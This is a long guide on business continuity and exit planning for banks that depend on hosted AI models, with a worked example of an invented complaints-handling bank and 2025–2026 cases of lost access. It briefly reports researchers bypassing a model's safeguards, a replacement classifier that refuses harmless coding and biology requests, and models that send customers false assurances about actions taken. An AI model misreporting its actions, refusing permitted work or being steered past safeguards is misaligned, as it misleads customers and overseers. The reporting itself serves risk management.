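**Text saved from the bad version can affect the restored one.** A program that holds a conversation through an API usually resends the earlier messages with each request. If the bad version wrote some of them, the restored version may continue in the same manner. ChatGPT can also save memories about a user, and the April 2025 update changed when GPT-4o saved them. OpenAI did not mention in either of its accounts what happened to the memories from those days.

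The invented bank would have this problem if the model wrote a summary of each complaint into the customer's file. A summary that wrongly recorded an admission of fault could lead the restored version to offer compensation months later. The bank can use the release number to find the summaries the bad update wrote and have the restored version rewrite them from the original complaints.

**Sometimes the fault is in a part of the service the customer can't see.** When GPT-5 launched, the software that chose between its faster and slower variants broke for much of a day. As a result, the model "seemed way dumber," Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and unintentionally reduced the Extended setting as well, which it didn't restore until February 4. Extended stayed selected for users who had chosen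 it, so they had no setting to change back. In such cases a customer can report the problem, try another host or model, and wait.

Restoring the earlier version of the model doesn't undo actions already taken, such as paying a refund or sending a letter. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec that models should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. That helps, but a bad update may weaken this caution, so the bank's own systems should delay such actions. If the bank holds each refund for one working day and discovers the fault at the end of the fifth day, it can cancel that day's refunds but not those from the first four. It would probably also have to honor most of the 150 unwarranted offers, since taking back a written promise would bring a second complaint from the same customer.

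## Losing access and switching to an alternative

A bank can return to an older version only while it has access to the provider's models. When access ends, the bank needs another model or enough staff to do the work by hand. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the notice customers received ranged from none to six months.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* listed the model's end of life on Amazon Bedrock as no sooner than June 9, 2027.

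At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

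Changing hosts didn't restore access. AWS had offered Fable 5 on Bedrock in Virginia and Stockholm, but Anthropic asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Amazon posted its notice at 9:26 pm Eastern, about four hours after the directive arrived. The outage tracker Pingoru copied the notice in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). A European bank would have lost the model even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because nearly all its staff would have counted as foreign nationals.

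The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Customers could not have predicted the directive from a retirement schedule.

Older Claude models kept working, so when GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, it could still offer Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Many of GitHub's business customers may have noticed nothing, because Fable 5 was off until an administrator enabled it. GitLab, a rival coding platform, had more trouble. GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026) records that everyone who selected Fable 5 in its chat tool got an error. Engineers then removed the model from the product, and users had to choose another one by hand.

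On June 14, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses.

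Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few of these customers can have depended on it, and they mostly lost the opportunity to use it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm losing a model causes, though it is good evidence of how quickly one can become unavailable.

Access returned in stages. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. It promised cloud customers only that their access would follow as quickly as possible, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found Fable 5 working on Bedrock on July 1.

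Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users found the model worse than before, with coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions refused. The complaints about coding fit Anthropic's description. Anyone who had tested Fable 5 before the withdrawal needed to test it again.

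The same thing could happen again because, according to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose license requirements if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

### The federal ban on Anthropic's models

The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, removed the company from its main purchasing schedule and its AI testing site.

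The deadline was unclear. PBS News reported that most agencies had to stop immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). NASA also worked to a six-month deadline, while the Department of Health and Human Services switched Claude off and then waited for guidance.

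FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* shows how much the difficulty of switching varied between agencies. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had used Claude for coding, and a spokesman said they had moved "easily" to tools from OpenAI and Google. The Office of Personnel Management was still trying Claude out and expected no effect on its work. NASA had one Claude-based chatbot in a pilot and another planned, and it wasn't clear whether NASA had another model for either.

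The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, has thousands of users. Its designers built it to work with several models, and a source at the department told FedScoop that the ban vindicated this approach. The department kept the service running by switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). The switch probably made StateChat worse at answering questions about recent events. Staff with custom assistants running on Claude had until March 6, a week after the order, to move to something else.

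Some agencies also had hidden dependencies. FedScoop read the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies, and about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's inventory mentioned neither, despite its 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through a security company, Andesite AI, which accessed it through Amazon Bedrock. After the ban, the health department told its divisions to work out which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, work that is much easier to do before an order arrives.

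A court paused the ban on March 26, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic to its previous status. An agency that had deleted its Claude prompts and tests would have had to rebuild them to switch back after only 27 days. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the government-wide ban in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate blacklisting by two votes to one on September 25.

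The Pentagon needed more than the original six months. In mid-September it was still moving its classified AI work and expected to finish by October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Most organizations should be faster because classified networks are unusually hard to change, but the Pentagon's migration was also fast-tracked under a great deal of political pressure.

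### Anthropic's cut in supply to Windsurf

A provider can also cut off a customer for business reasons. In June 2025, soon after news that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and cited limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025).

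Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), first issued by Windsurf before Cognition bought the company, describes how Windsurf responded. Windsurf had some capacity for the same models through other hosts, but not enough for all its users. It ended direct access for free and trial users, let people connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users. By July 16, about six weeks later, paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

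Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity throughout, so willingness to pay wasn't enough to keep its access. The invented bank doesn't compete with Anthropic and is unlikely to lose access directly in the same way. But its software vendor might if a rival of the model's provider bought the vendor, and the bank could then lose its model because of a deal it had no part in.

### Which alternatives would have helped

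| Alternative | Fable 5, June 2026 | Federal agencies, 2026 | Windsurf, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same provider | Yes | No, the ban covered them all | No, Anthropic cut the older models |
| Same model, another host | No | No | Partly, for lack of capacity |
| Another provider | Yes | Yes | Yes, though many users wanted Claude |
| Open-weight model | Yes, if good enough for the work | Yes, if the agency could approve it | Yes, with the same drawback |
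| Manual work | Yes, for small volumes | Yes, for trials such as the personnel office's | No, the product was an AI tool |

An **older model from the same provider** is the easiest fallback to arrange because the contract and software stay the same and the prompts probably need little work. It protects a customer against a bad release or the loss of one model, which are more likely than the loss of a whole provider. It does not help if the provider fails, ends the contract or becomes unlawful to use.

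A second host protects against an outage or a fault in the first host's servers, and sometimes against an early retirement date, but not against a decision by the provider or its government. It also needs preparation. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, a customer had to let Amazon share its data with Anthropic, which moved the data outside Amazon's security boundary. At launch, the setting for this wasn't available in Amazon's web console. A bank's privacy staff would want more than a few hours to review the data sharing.

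Only **another provider** or an **open-weight model** would have helped in all three cases. To switch to another provider, the bank needs to have signed a contract, adapted its prompt and confirmed that the new model passes its regression suite before the emergency. An open-weight model requires the same preparation, except perhaps the contract, plus machines and people who can run it, but nobody can switch off a copy the bank has downloaded. If the bank rents the machines, it still depends on the company that owns them, but it can move the same weights to another company's machines.

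**Manual work** needs no technology and suits the cases that matter most. The bank's seven staff can answer 210 complaints a day by hand, which might cover every report of fraud and every letter from a bereaved relative. But the model also sorts the complaints, so without it staff would have to find the urgent ones themselves. Skimming all 1,000 of the day's complaints for a minute each would leave time for only about 143 full answers. A simple keyword filter, prepared beforehand, would find most of the urgent complaints and save most of the skimming time.

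### Alternatives that fail together

Two products from different companies can depend on the same model. Copilot and GitLab lost access to Fable 5 on the same weekend, so a team that kept one as a backup for the other would have had to change models in both.

A European bank that uses Anthropic and keeps OpenAI in reserve is protected against a commercial dispute with either company, but American export controls could apply to both. The June directive was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One case isn't enough to estimate how often this will happen. A bank outside the United States that can't tolerate the risk should have at least one alternative that doesn't depend on an American company for continued access, such as a model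 it has already downloaded.

The bank's customers can also rule out a provider. Kahn reports that the Pentagon barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's models on government contracts. A firm with a few such contracts might need a second model for that work but could keep using Anthropic's models elsewhere.

The least visible link between alternatives is that they can all run short of capacity at once. Windsurf knew which other hosts had its models and was willing to pay them, but they couldn't supply enough capacity at a few days' notice. The invented bank needs far less, since its 1,000 complaints a day come to just over two a minute during working hours. Almost any host could handle that unless thousands of other customers arrived the same morning.

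### Escrow of model weights

Escrow probably wouldn't have helped anyone in these cases. Anthropic stayed solvent, so an agreement to release the weights on insolvency would never have taken effect. The June directive restricted access to the models themselves, so it would presumably have covered a copy in escrow too. Federal agencies couldn't have used such a copy either, because the order banned the technology. A contract that released the weights whenever supply stopped might have helped Windsurf, but Anthropic is unlikely to have signed one that could give its weights to a company OpenAI was about to buy.

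The leading providers of closed models don't seem to normally offer escrow. OpenAI's dedicated capacity for retired models and Anthropic's promise to preserve old weights both leave the weights with the provider. Escrow is a more realistic request of a small vendor that has trained a specialized model for a few customers, and such a vendor is also more likely to go out of business.

For general work such as drafting letters, a downloaded open-weight model serves the same purpose with less negotiation, because the bank holds the copy from the start. The bank should store the weights together with the license and a working version of the software that runs the model.

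### What a customer can take along

| What the customer has | Can it move? | What the move requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Adapting them to the new model |
| Test cases and correct answers | Yes | A copy outside the provider's systems |
| Logs and staff corrections | Yes | An export, if the provider or vendor stores them |
| Training examples | Yes | A new round of training |
| Fine-tuned weights of a closed model | No | Training another model on the same examples |
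| Embeddings | Not usefully | Computing them again from the original texts |
| Hosted features | No | Rebuilding them or doing without |

The bank can keep everything in the first four rows on its own systems at almost no cost. Staff corrections may be the most valuable, because they record what the bank's reviewers consider a good letter, and a new provider can't supply that information.

A customer can lose hosted features without leaving the provider. OpenAI gave 180 days' notice that it would shut down reusable prompts, its testing tool Evals, and Agent Builder, which customers used to assemble agents. It told customers to move their prompts into their own code and their tests to Promptfoo, a testing tool they can run on their own machines. By mid-November Evals was already read-only, so a team with its regression suite there could still view old results but had to move the suite before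 testing a new model.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a customer's own examples, which produces a new set of weights. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, the day OpenAI notified developers of the change. On July 2, OpenAI also removed access for organizations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

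Under the 60-day rule, a customer who kept a fine-tuned model purely as a fallback could have lost the ability to retrain it because they had never needed to use it. Sending the model a few requests a month would have preserved that ability, at least until January.

A fine-tuned model also stops working when its base model is retired. One based on GPT-4.1 stops working on January 14, eight days after the last date for new training jobs. If OpenAI allows tuning of a suitable newer model, the customer can train a replacement in time. It can also try to get the same results from a prompt, or use its training examples to tune a model elsewhere. A customer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the result as long as it likes.

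Embeddings are easy to forget because users never see them. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose the invented bank uses embeddings to find past complaints that resemble a new one. It computes and stores a list for every old complaint, then computes one for the new complaint and looks for the closest match.

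The numbers are meaningful only relative to other numbers from the same model. A different embedding model may produce lists of another length, and even when the lengths match, the positions have different meanings, so comparing lists from the two models gives close to random results. The bank can't reliably convert its old lists, so it has to compute new ones from the original texts.

Re-embedding five years of complaints, or 1.2 million texts, would take 3 hours 20 minutes at 100 texts a second, or about 33 hours if the new provider limited the bank to ten a second. Either fits within the three working days the bank can manage without its model, provided it kept the texts. Losing a drafting model doesn't require re-embedding if the embeddings come from a separate model that still works, which is a good reason to choose the two separately.

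### Routing requests between providers

A routing layer is software that sits between an organization's programs and several models. The programs send every request in one format, and the router converts it to the format the chosen model uses, then converts the answer back. If the first model fails, the router can try the next one on a list. Bedrock offers part of this through its Converse API, which lets a program call different models by changing the model name in its request.

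At the invented bank, a router might send each complaint to the main model and retry once if it gets an error. After five complaints in a row had failed, it would send everything to the second provider and alert the person in charge. The bank receives about 2.2 complaints a minute, so five failures would take less than three minutes. The router would then try the main model every few minutes, but it wouldn't switch back until that person agreed.

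Such a rule would have helped GitLab in June, when its users saw errors until they picked another model themselves. Choosing manually is acceptable in a chat tool, where someone is watching the screen, but much less so in a program that runs overnight.

A router lets an organization switch models without changing its software, but the answers still change. StateChat's users could have noticed this when they asked about recent events. The router should therefore store a separate tested prompt and settings for each model.

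Switching models can also change the data terms. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days to detect misuse, but GitHub offered the other Claude models in Copilot with no retention. A router that moved requests from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 because Opus was busy would have put customers' data under different retention rules without raising an error.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check, before they reroute work, whether internal policies, promises to customers, data restrictions or validation rules require a further review. It also recommends recording when access ended and which model took over. The bank can do this review in advance for every model on the router's list. It should also show reviewers which model wrote each draft. Otherwise its own router will switch models without reviewers knowing, which is the kind of silent change the bank worries about from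 providers.

The law firm also warns that a vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stops it. That could be a legal problem if the model is under export controls, so the router also needs a way to block a model completely.

If another company runs the router, all of the bank's alternatives depend on that company too. A few hundred lines of the bank's own code, with a direct connection to each provider, would be enough for one task like this. A company with dozens of applications may reasonably prefer to buy a router, but it should keep one route to a model that bypasses the router.

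### How good the fallback has to be

The June withdrawal lasted 12 working days, from Monday, June 15, to Tuesday, June 30. The invented bank needs 77 days to change models, so it couldn't have had Fable 5 in service after three days. But if it lost a model it already relied on for the same period and had no fallback, 9,480 complaints would be left waiting, more than three times its tolerance of 3,000.

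| What the invented bank does | Complaints handled a day | Waiting after 12 days | Days to clear at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything by hand | 210 | 9,480 | 190 |
| Switches at once; drafts take 3.5 minutes to check | 900 | 1,200 | 24 |
| Switches at once; drafts take 4.2 minutes | 750 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Switches at once; drafts take 5 minutes | 630 | 4,440 | 89 |
| Switches on the fourth morning; drafts take 3 minutes | 210, then 1,050 | 1,920 | 38 |

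A permanent replacement has to produce drafts that staff can check in 3.15 minutes. If the bank needs a fallback for only 12 days, staff can spend up to 4.2 minutes checking each draft, 40% longer than with the usual model, and the bank will still be within its tolerance. A fairly weak model that is ready on the first morning may therefore be good enough. The bank could also use it for three days while it prepares a better one.

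This makes open-weight models more attractive than their general ranking suggests. After the withdrawal, Anthropic tested several models that it considers less capable than Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to the open-weight K2 line from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.7 identified the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report and could produce the same demonstration of an attack. However, the tasks were few and fairly simple, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5's results were unremarkable. At Verint, the open-weight Qwen3-32B did better than Claude 3 Haiku on the company's own questions, but Haiku was an old and small model.

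Neither result measures the gap on harder tasks, such as long programming tasks, where it is likely to be larger. For complaint letters, the bank can measure the gap by having reviewers time themselves on 50 drafts from each model, which takes an afternoon.

There is less evidence on switching costs. The Treasury and the Pentagon show how much switching can vary, but neither published what its move cost. The invented bank can estimate what staying ready to switch would take. Suppose it has already adapted its prompt for a second provider and sends that provider 20 complaints a day. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, this costs about $3.60 a month. Checking the drafts takes an hour of the reviewers' spare time each day, or about 240 hours a year. Part of that hour replaces ordinary work, because the drafts can go to customers.

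Without a fallback, a 12-day loss of access would leave 474 hours of extra checking after the model came back, about as many hours as it takes to keep a fallback ready for two years. A customer complaint that arrived on the day the model returned would wait about nine working days, and the backlog would take more than nine months to clear.

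## Writing the exit plan, rehearsing it and judging it

A fallback is of little use if only one engineer knows how to start it. The exit plan should be short enough for a colleague to follow under pressure. The bank needs a separate plan for each use of a model, because a tool that drafts complaint letters and one that searches old contracts will have different tolerances and probably different fallbacks.

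### The plan on one page

According to DLA Piper's *New ECB Guidelines on Outsourcing Cloud Services*, the European Central Bank (ECB) thinks an exit plan should cover critical milestones, the tasks and skills required, and estimates of time and cost. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects a firm to establish who signs off the plan and who decides to activate it.

The table applies this to the invented bank, assuming it uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model's earliest retirement date is real, but the tests and their results are invented.

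| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service | Sorting complaints and drafting replies, 1,000 a working day |
| Tolerance | A backlog of 3,000, which the bank passes on the fourth day without a model |
| Main model | `claude-sonnet-4-6` on the Claude API |
| Earliest retirement | February 17, 2027; work on the successor began on December 2, 2026 |
| Rollback | Previous prompt, settings and code; no earlier model |
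| Fallback | GPT-6 Sol on OpenAI's API, with its own prompt |
| If both fail | Staff answer 210 a day by hand, starting with fraud and bereavement |
| Within an hour | The engineer on duty confirms the failure; the head of complaints or a deputy activates the plan |
| Same day | Engineers start the fallback; the supplier manager asks the provider when access will return |
| By the end of day 2 | The fallback is ready to write every draft, and a validator has read 50 of them |
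| From day 3 | One temporary reviewer joins until the backlog is gone |
| Success | Backlog never above 3,000, and gone ten working days after the fallback starts; drafts checked in 3.15 minutes or less |
| Cost | $9 a month and 45 staff hours a year; eight days of temporary staff if the bank activates the plan |
| Last test | November 17–18, 2026: fallback ready after two working days |
| Next test | January 13, 2027: main model blocked for a day |

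A real plan would have names and phone numbers instead of the job titles. The bank should keep a copy of the plan, the fallback's prompt and the test cases somewhere staff can reach without the accounts or software that might have failed.

If the bank used Claude Sonnet 4.5 before this model, it can't return to Sonnet 4.5 on the same API, which no longer offers it. Until the successor goes live, the bank can undo only its own changes and would need the fallback for any other fault. The bank can discover this by filling in the rollback entry, without a rehearsal.

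### Triggers that someone can measure

A good trigger has a numerical threshold, a time period and a person who monitors it. "Serious deterioration in quality" is a poor trigger because two managers can disagree for a week about whether it has happened.

| Response | Trigger at the invented bank |
|---|---|
| Roll back | Drafts offer compensation at least 120 times a day, two days in a row |
| Roll back | Reviewers remove 20 or more false assurances in one day |
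| Roll back | One letter reveals another customer's details |
| Planned exit | The provider's successor model still fails the regression suite or the alignment tests after three weeks of work on the prompt |
| Planned exit | For the second time in a year, an unannounced change by the provider sets off a rollback trigger |
| Stressed exit | The model gives no usable answers for an hour |
| Stressed exit | The provider or a government announces that access will end in fewer than 77 days, with no tested successor available |
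| Stressed exit | A dangerous fault continues after a rollback, or the bank has nothing to roll back to |

A false assurance is a statement such as "we have stopped the payment" when nobody has stopped it. It is an alignment failure because the model may have understood the complaint and still misreported what the bank did. It can also do more harm than a wrongly sorted complaint, since a customer who believes the payment has been stopped won't call to stop it.

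Suppose reviewers normally remove ten false assurances a day from the 1,000 drafts. Chance alone would raise the count to 20 less than once a year, so the bank can act on a single day's count that high. Some false assurances will get past reviewers because they read well, so the bank should also run its honesty probes every week and investigate if the model fails them more often than before.

The last trigger in the table covers a model that still works but that the bank no longer trusts. Galletti and Goldman, in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, point out that compliance staff may suspend an available system because they doubt its output. The provider's status page would show no problem, but the backlog would grow as quickly as in an outage.

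For a stressed exit, the bank can calculate the latest time at which it must start the fallback. Its backlog grows by 790 a day and the fallback takes two days to start, so:

latest start = 3,000 ÷ 790 − 2 ≈ 1.8 working days after the failure

The bank shouldn't wait nearly that long. Each day of delay adds 790 complaints, which take about 16 working days to clear at 50 a day. After one hour, only about 105 are waiting. Starting the fallback commits the bank to very little, because the engineers can stop if the main model returns that afternoon, and the bank can decide later whether to end the contract.

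### What each rehearsal can prove

In a January 2026 white paper for financial firms, Microsoft describes the "tabletop" exercise as the most common test of an exit plan. People talk through a scenario, their roles and the timetable. More demanding tests include trial exports of data, checks of the alternative system and partial migrations. A model is much easier to swap than a core banking system, so a bank can test its exit from a model more thoroughly.

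| Rehearsal | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise, two hours | People know their roles and have the authority they need | Whether anything works |
| Timed start of the fallback | How long it takes to get a usable draft | Whether the fallback can handle a full day |
| Answering by hand for a morning | Whether staff still can, and how fast | How they would cope for a week |
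| 5% of complaints through the fallback, all year | Access, prompt and quality on live work | Whether it can handle 20 times as many |
| Blocking the main model for a day | Capacity, checking time and the router | A long absence, or a rush by other customers |

Talking through an exit takes little effort and reveals more problems than engineers tend to expect. For example, a team may find that nobody knows who can approve sending customers' data to the second provider. *Digital dependence of the financial sector*, a 2025 report by the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) and central bank (DNB) that draws on interviews with firms, found that thinking through a disruption helped firms clarify their remaining options, even where the remedies were hard to put in place.

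The morning of manual work tests the plan's assumption about how much staff can do without the model, which easily goes out of date. Galletti and Goldman ask whether banks could run their manual processes at scale with their current staff and skills, since many have cut back those processes after adopting AI. At the invented bank, the estimate of 15 minutes per letter may date from when staff wrote letters every day. If a letter now takes 20 minutes, the team can answer only about 157 complaints a day. That barely changes the backlog, but 53 fewer urgent customers get an answer each day.

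Blocking the main model can harm real customers if the fallback fails, and the Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to manage the risks that a test itself creates. The bank should choose a day with no backlog and agree in advance when to restore the model if the fallback isn't working. If it blocks the model at nine and restores it at eleven because no drafts have appeared, about 210 complaints will be waiting, and the team will need just over four working days to catch up. That delay is acceptable because the bank discovers the problem on a day it chose. The bank should also run its alignment tests on the fallback before the rehearsal.

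In the speech *Europe's digital autonomy*, Maijoor (2026), head of supervision at the Dutch central bank, asks firms to test whole chains of systems with their main suppliers and to rehearse for sanctions that force a supplier to suspend its service. A bank rehearsing alone cannot test what happens when many other customers switch to the same fallback at once. If ten banks rehearsed together, they might find that eight had named the same fallback.

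### What a recovery time hides

In the invented bank's November test, the engineers had to start the fallback as though the main model were unavailable. The main model kept running, so no customer had to wait. Starting the fallback took two working days, most of which the engineers spent dealing with an account limit that was too low for live work and finding someone to approve the transfer of data.

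A two-day recovery is within the three days the bank can manage without a model, so a report that gave only the recovery time would show a pass. But by then 1,580 complaints would be waiting, and at 50 a day the team would need about 32 working days to clear them.

| After the fallback starts | Working days |
|---|---|
| The bank could survive another two-day start | 4 |
| The bank could again survive three full days without a model | 19 |
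| The backlog is gone | 32 |

On the first morning of the fallback, the bank could tolerate only one more full day without a model. Even though its plan had worked, a second failure that week could easily exceed that limit.

For more than six weeks, the reviewers would also lose the spare time they use to label test cases. An outage in December could therefore delay the move to a successor model and leave the bank unready when `claude-sonnet-4-6` reaches its earliest retirement date.

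The 32-day estimate is also sensitive to small changes. Each reviewer checks 150 drafts a day, so one person's sick day without cover undoes three days of progress. If the fallback's drafts took 3.1 minutes to check instead of 3, clearing the backlog would take about 98 working days. Adding one temporary reviewer would cut the 32 days to eight, which is why the plan includes one. The bank should arrange that person's training and system access in advance so that the eight days don't start late.

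The better remedy is to shorten the start. From December, the bank sends 5% of its complaints, or 1,000 a month, through the fallback and uses the resulting drafts. At GPT-6 Sol's prices this costs about $9 a month, less what the main model would have cost for the same complaints. If the drafts are as quick to check as the main model's, the reviewers lose no time. Suppose engineers also spend six days a year, or 45 hours, adapting and retesting the prompt as the fallback model changes.

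The 1,000 drafts each month show that the account, the data approval and the prompt still work. With those already in place, the bank might start the fallback within an hour. About 105 complaints would then be waiting, which the team could clear in little more than two days. The drafts are also a reasonable sample of the fallback's behavior. If a fault appears in none of them, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. January's test will show whether the account can handle all 1,000 complaints in one day, which running 50 a day can't show.

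### How real exit plans fare

Many firms struggle to show that their plans for a stressed exit would keep important services within tolerance, according to an article published by UK Finance, a trade body. The article attributes this to incomplete maps of dependencies and departments that don't share what they know. It also says that firms test too rarely for the failure of a supplier, rely on a few individuals, and can't always get the technical details they need from suppliers. Some firms can't outsource until they prove they have tested an exit plan. The views are the authors' own rather than UK Finance's, and the article gives no figures, so it is better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

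Supervisors have figures, but on broader questions than exit plans. In the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), 109 large banks judged that 12% of their contracts for critical functions didn't comply with European outsourcing guidelines, and the ECB warned that the true share could be higher. The banks had not audited about 60% of the non-compliant contracts in the previous three years. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. A bank with weak technology controls probably doesn't have an excellent exit plan, but neither review measured exit plans directly.

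Firms gave AFM and DNB a more favorable account of themselves. They said they regularly test their exit and continuity plans and revise them afterwards, though they had largely left out the loss of several major suppliers at once. They also said that losing generative AI would make them only slightly less efficient.

That last answer dates from 2025 and may no longer hold. The ECB asked every bank it supervises for an action plan on the risks of frontier AI models by the end of October 2026 and is now assessing the plans, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). The overview presents those risks mainly as a cyber defense issue, so the plans may barely cover losing a model.

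None of these reviews tested a bank's exit from an AI model. The US government's ban on Anthropic is probably the closest thing to a published exercise, though an unplanned one.

### Whether a full exit is realistic

Microsoft's *Managing concentration risk and exit requirements* argues that a full exit is often unrealistic for banks. Microsoft sells them cloud services and AI and would lose business if they left, but its case is a serious one. A bank may have chosen a supplier because no other offers the same thing. Even after moving, it may depend on the old supplier for updates to software it kept. Standby contracts with other suppliers are costly and hard to maintain. Where an exit would be "prohibitively expensive", the white paper recommends that the bank formally accept the risk and focus on continuity measures such as switching to another data center. It adds that regulators increasingly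 accept that perfect exits aren't always feasible.

Findings from financial supervisors, which don't sell cloud services, support much of this. AFM and DNB found that some firms had abandoned or rejected using two interchangeable clouds because of the cost and complexity. Many considered a return to their own data centers unrealistic, partly because they no longer had the expertise. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external suppliers were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. This means that about 78% of the critical functions outsourced to external suppliers were hard or impossible to move either way.

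Most of them are difficult rather than impossible, though. In the ECB's 2024 analysis, banks classed 5% of their critical contracts with external suppliers as impossible to substitute and 20% as impossible to bring back in-house. The later analysis may count differently, since it charts its results by spending. Maijoor accepts that switching is expensive and slow, and that no European supplier can yet replace the largest foreign ones. He still wants banks to prepare, because preparing shows them what they could realistically do in a disruption and what work remains.

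The difficulty also depends partly on suppliers' choices. *Towards digital autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Dutch authorities ACM, AFM, AP, DNB and RDI, calls for products that make it easier to switch vendors. A supplier that makes leaving expensive can't fairly treat the expense as unavoidable. Regulation may also add to the problem. Some firms told the Dutch supervisors that DORA's paperwork encourages them to use fewer suppliers, and that some smaller suppliers had left the financial market because they couldn't or wouldn't meet DORA's requirements.

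Microsoft's argument is much stronger for a whole cloud, with its databases, identity checks and years of stored records, than for one use of a model. The invented bank keeps its fallback ready for about $108 and 45 staff hours a year. A 12-day loss would lead to 474 hours of extra checking, so the fallback is worth keeping if the bank expects such a loss more than about once in ten years, even without counting the customers who would wait and the breach of the bank's tolerance.

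A plan for continuity within one supplier is not a substitute for an exit plan. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the model disappeared from every Amazon region at once. Microsoft acknowledges that moving to another of its regions may not count as an exit under DORA.

The bank can still reasonably accept the risk for some services. It should then write down the loss it is accepting, in the same units as its tolerance, and set a date to reconsider. For complaints, it would have to record a backlog above 3,000 on the fourth day, growing by 790 a day, and few executives would want to approve that to save $9 a month.

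### How to recognize a working plan

A reviewer should read the test records before the plan. A plan that people have tried usually has a past failure that led to a change, like the account limit in November. If every test was a complete success, the tests were probably only discussions, or someone chose them because they were easy to pass.

The reviewer can then compare the model identifiers in the last test with the ones in use today. If the bank has replaced either model since then, the test doesn't cover the current plan. The reviewer can also check the fallback's latest invoice, which should show about 1,000 requests a month at the invented bank. If it shows zero, nobody knows whether the account still works.

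Redoing the arithmetic helps, because the time to notice a failure, decide what to do and start the fallback all counts against the tolerance, and many plans will include only the last step. The reviewer should also ask who would clear the backlog and how long it would take. If the answer relies on the reviewers' spare time, those hours shouldn't also appear in the plan for testing a new model.

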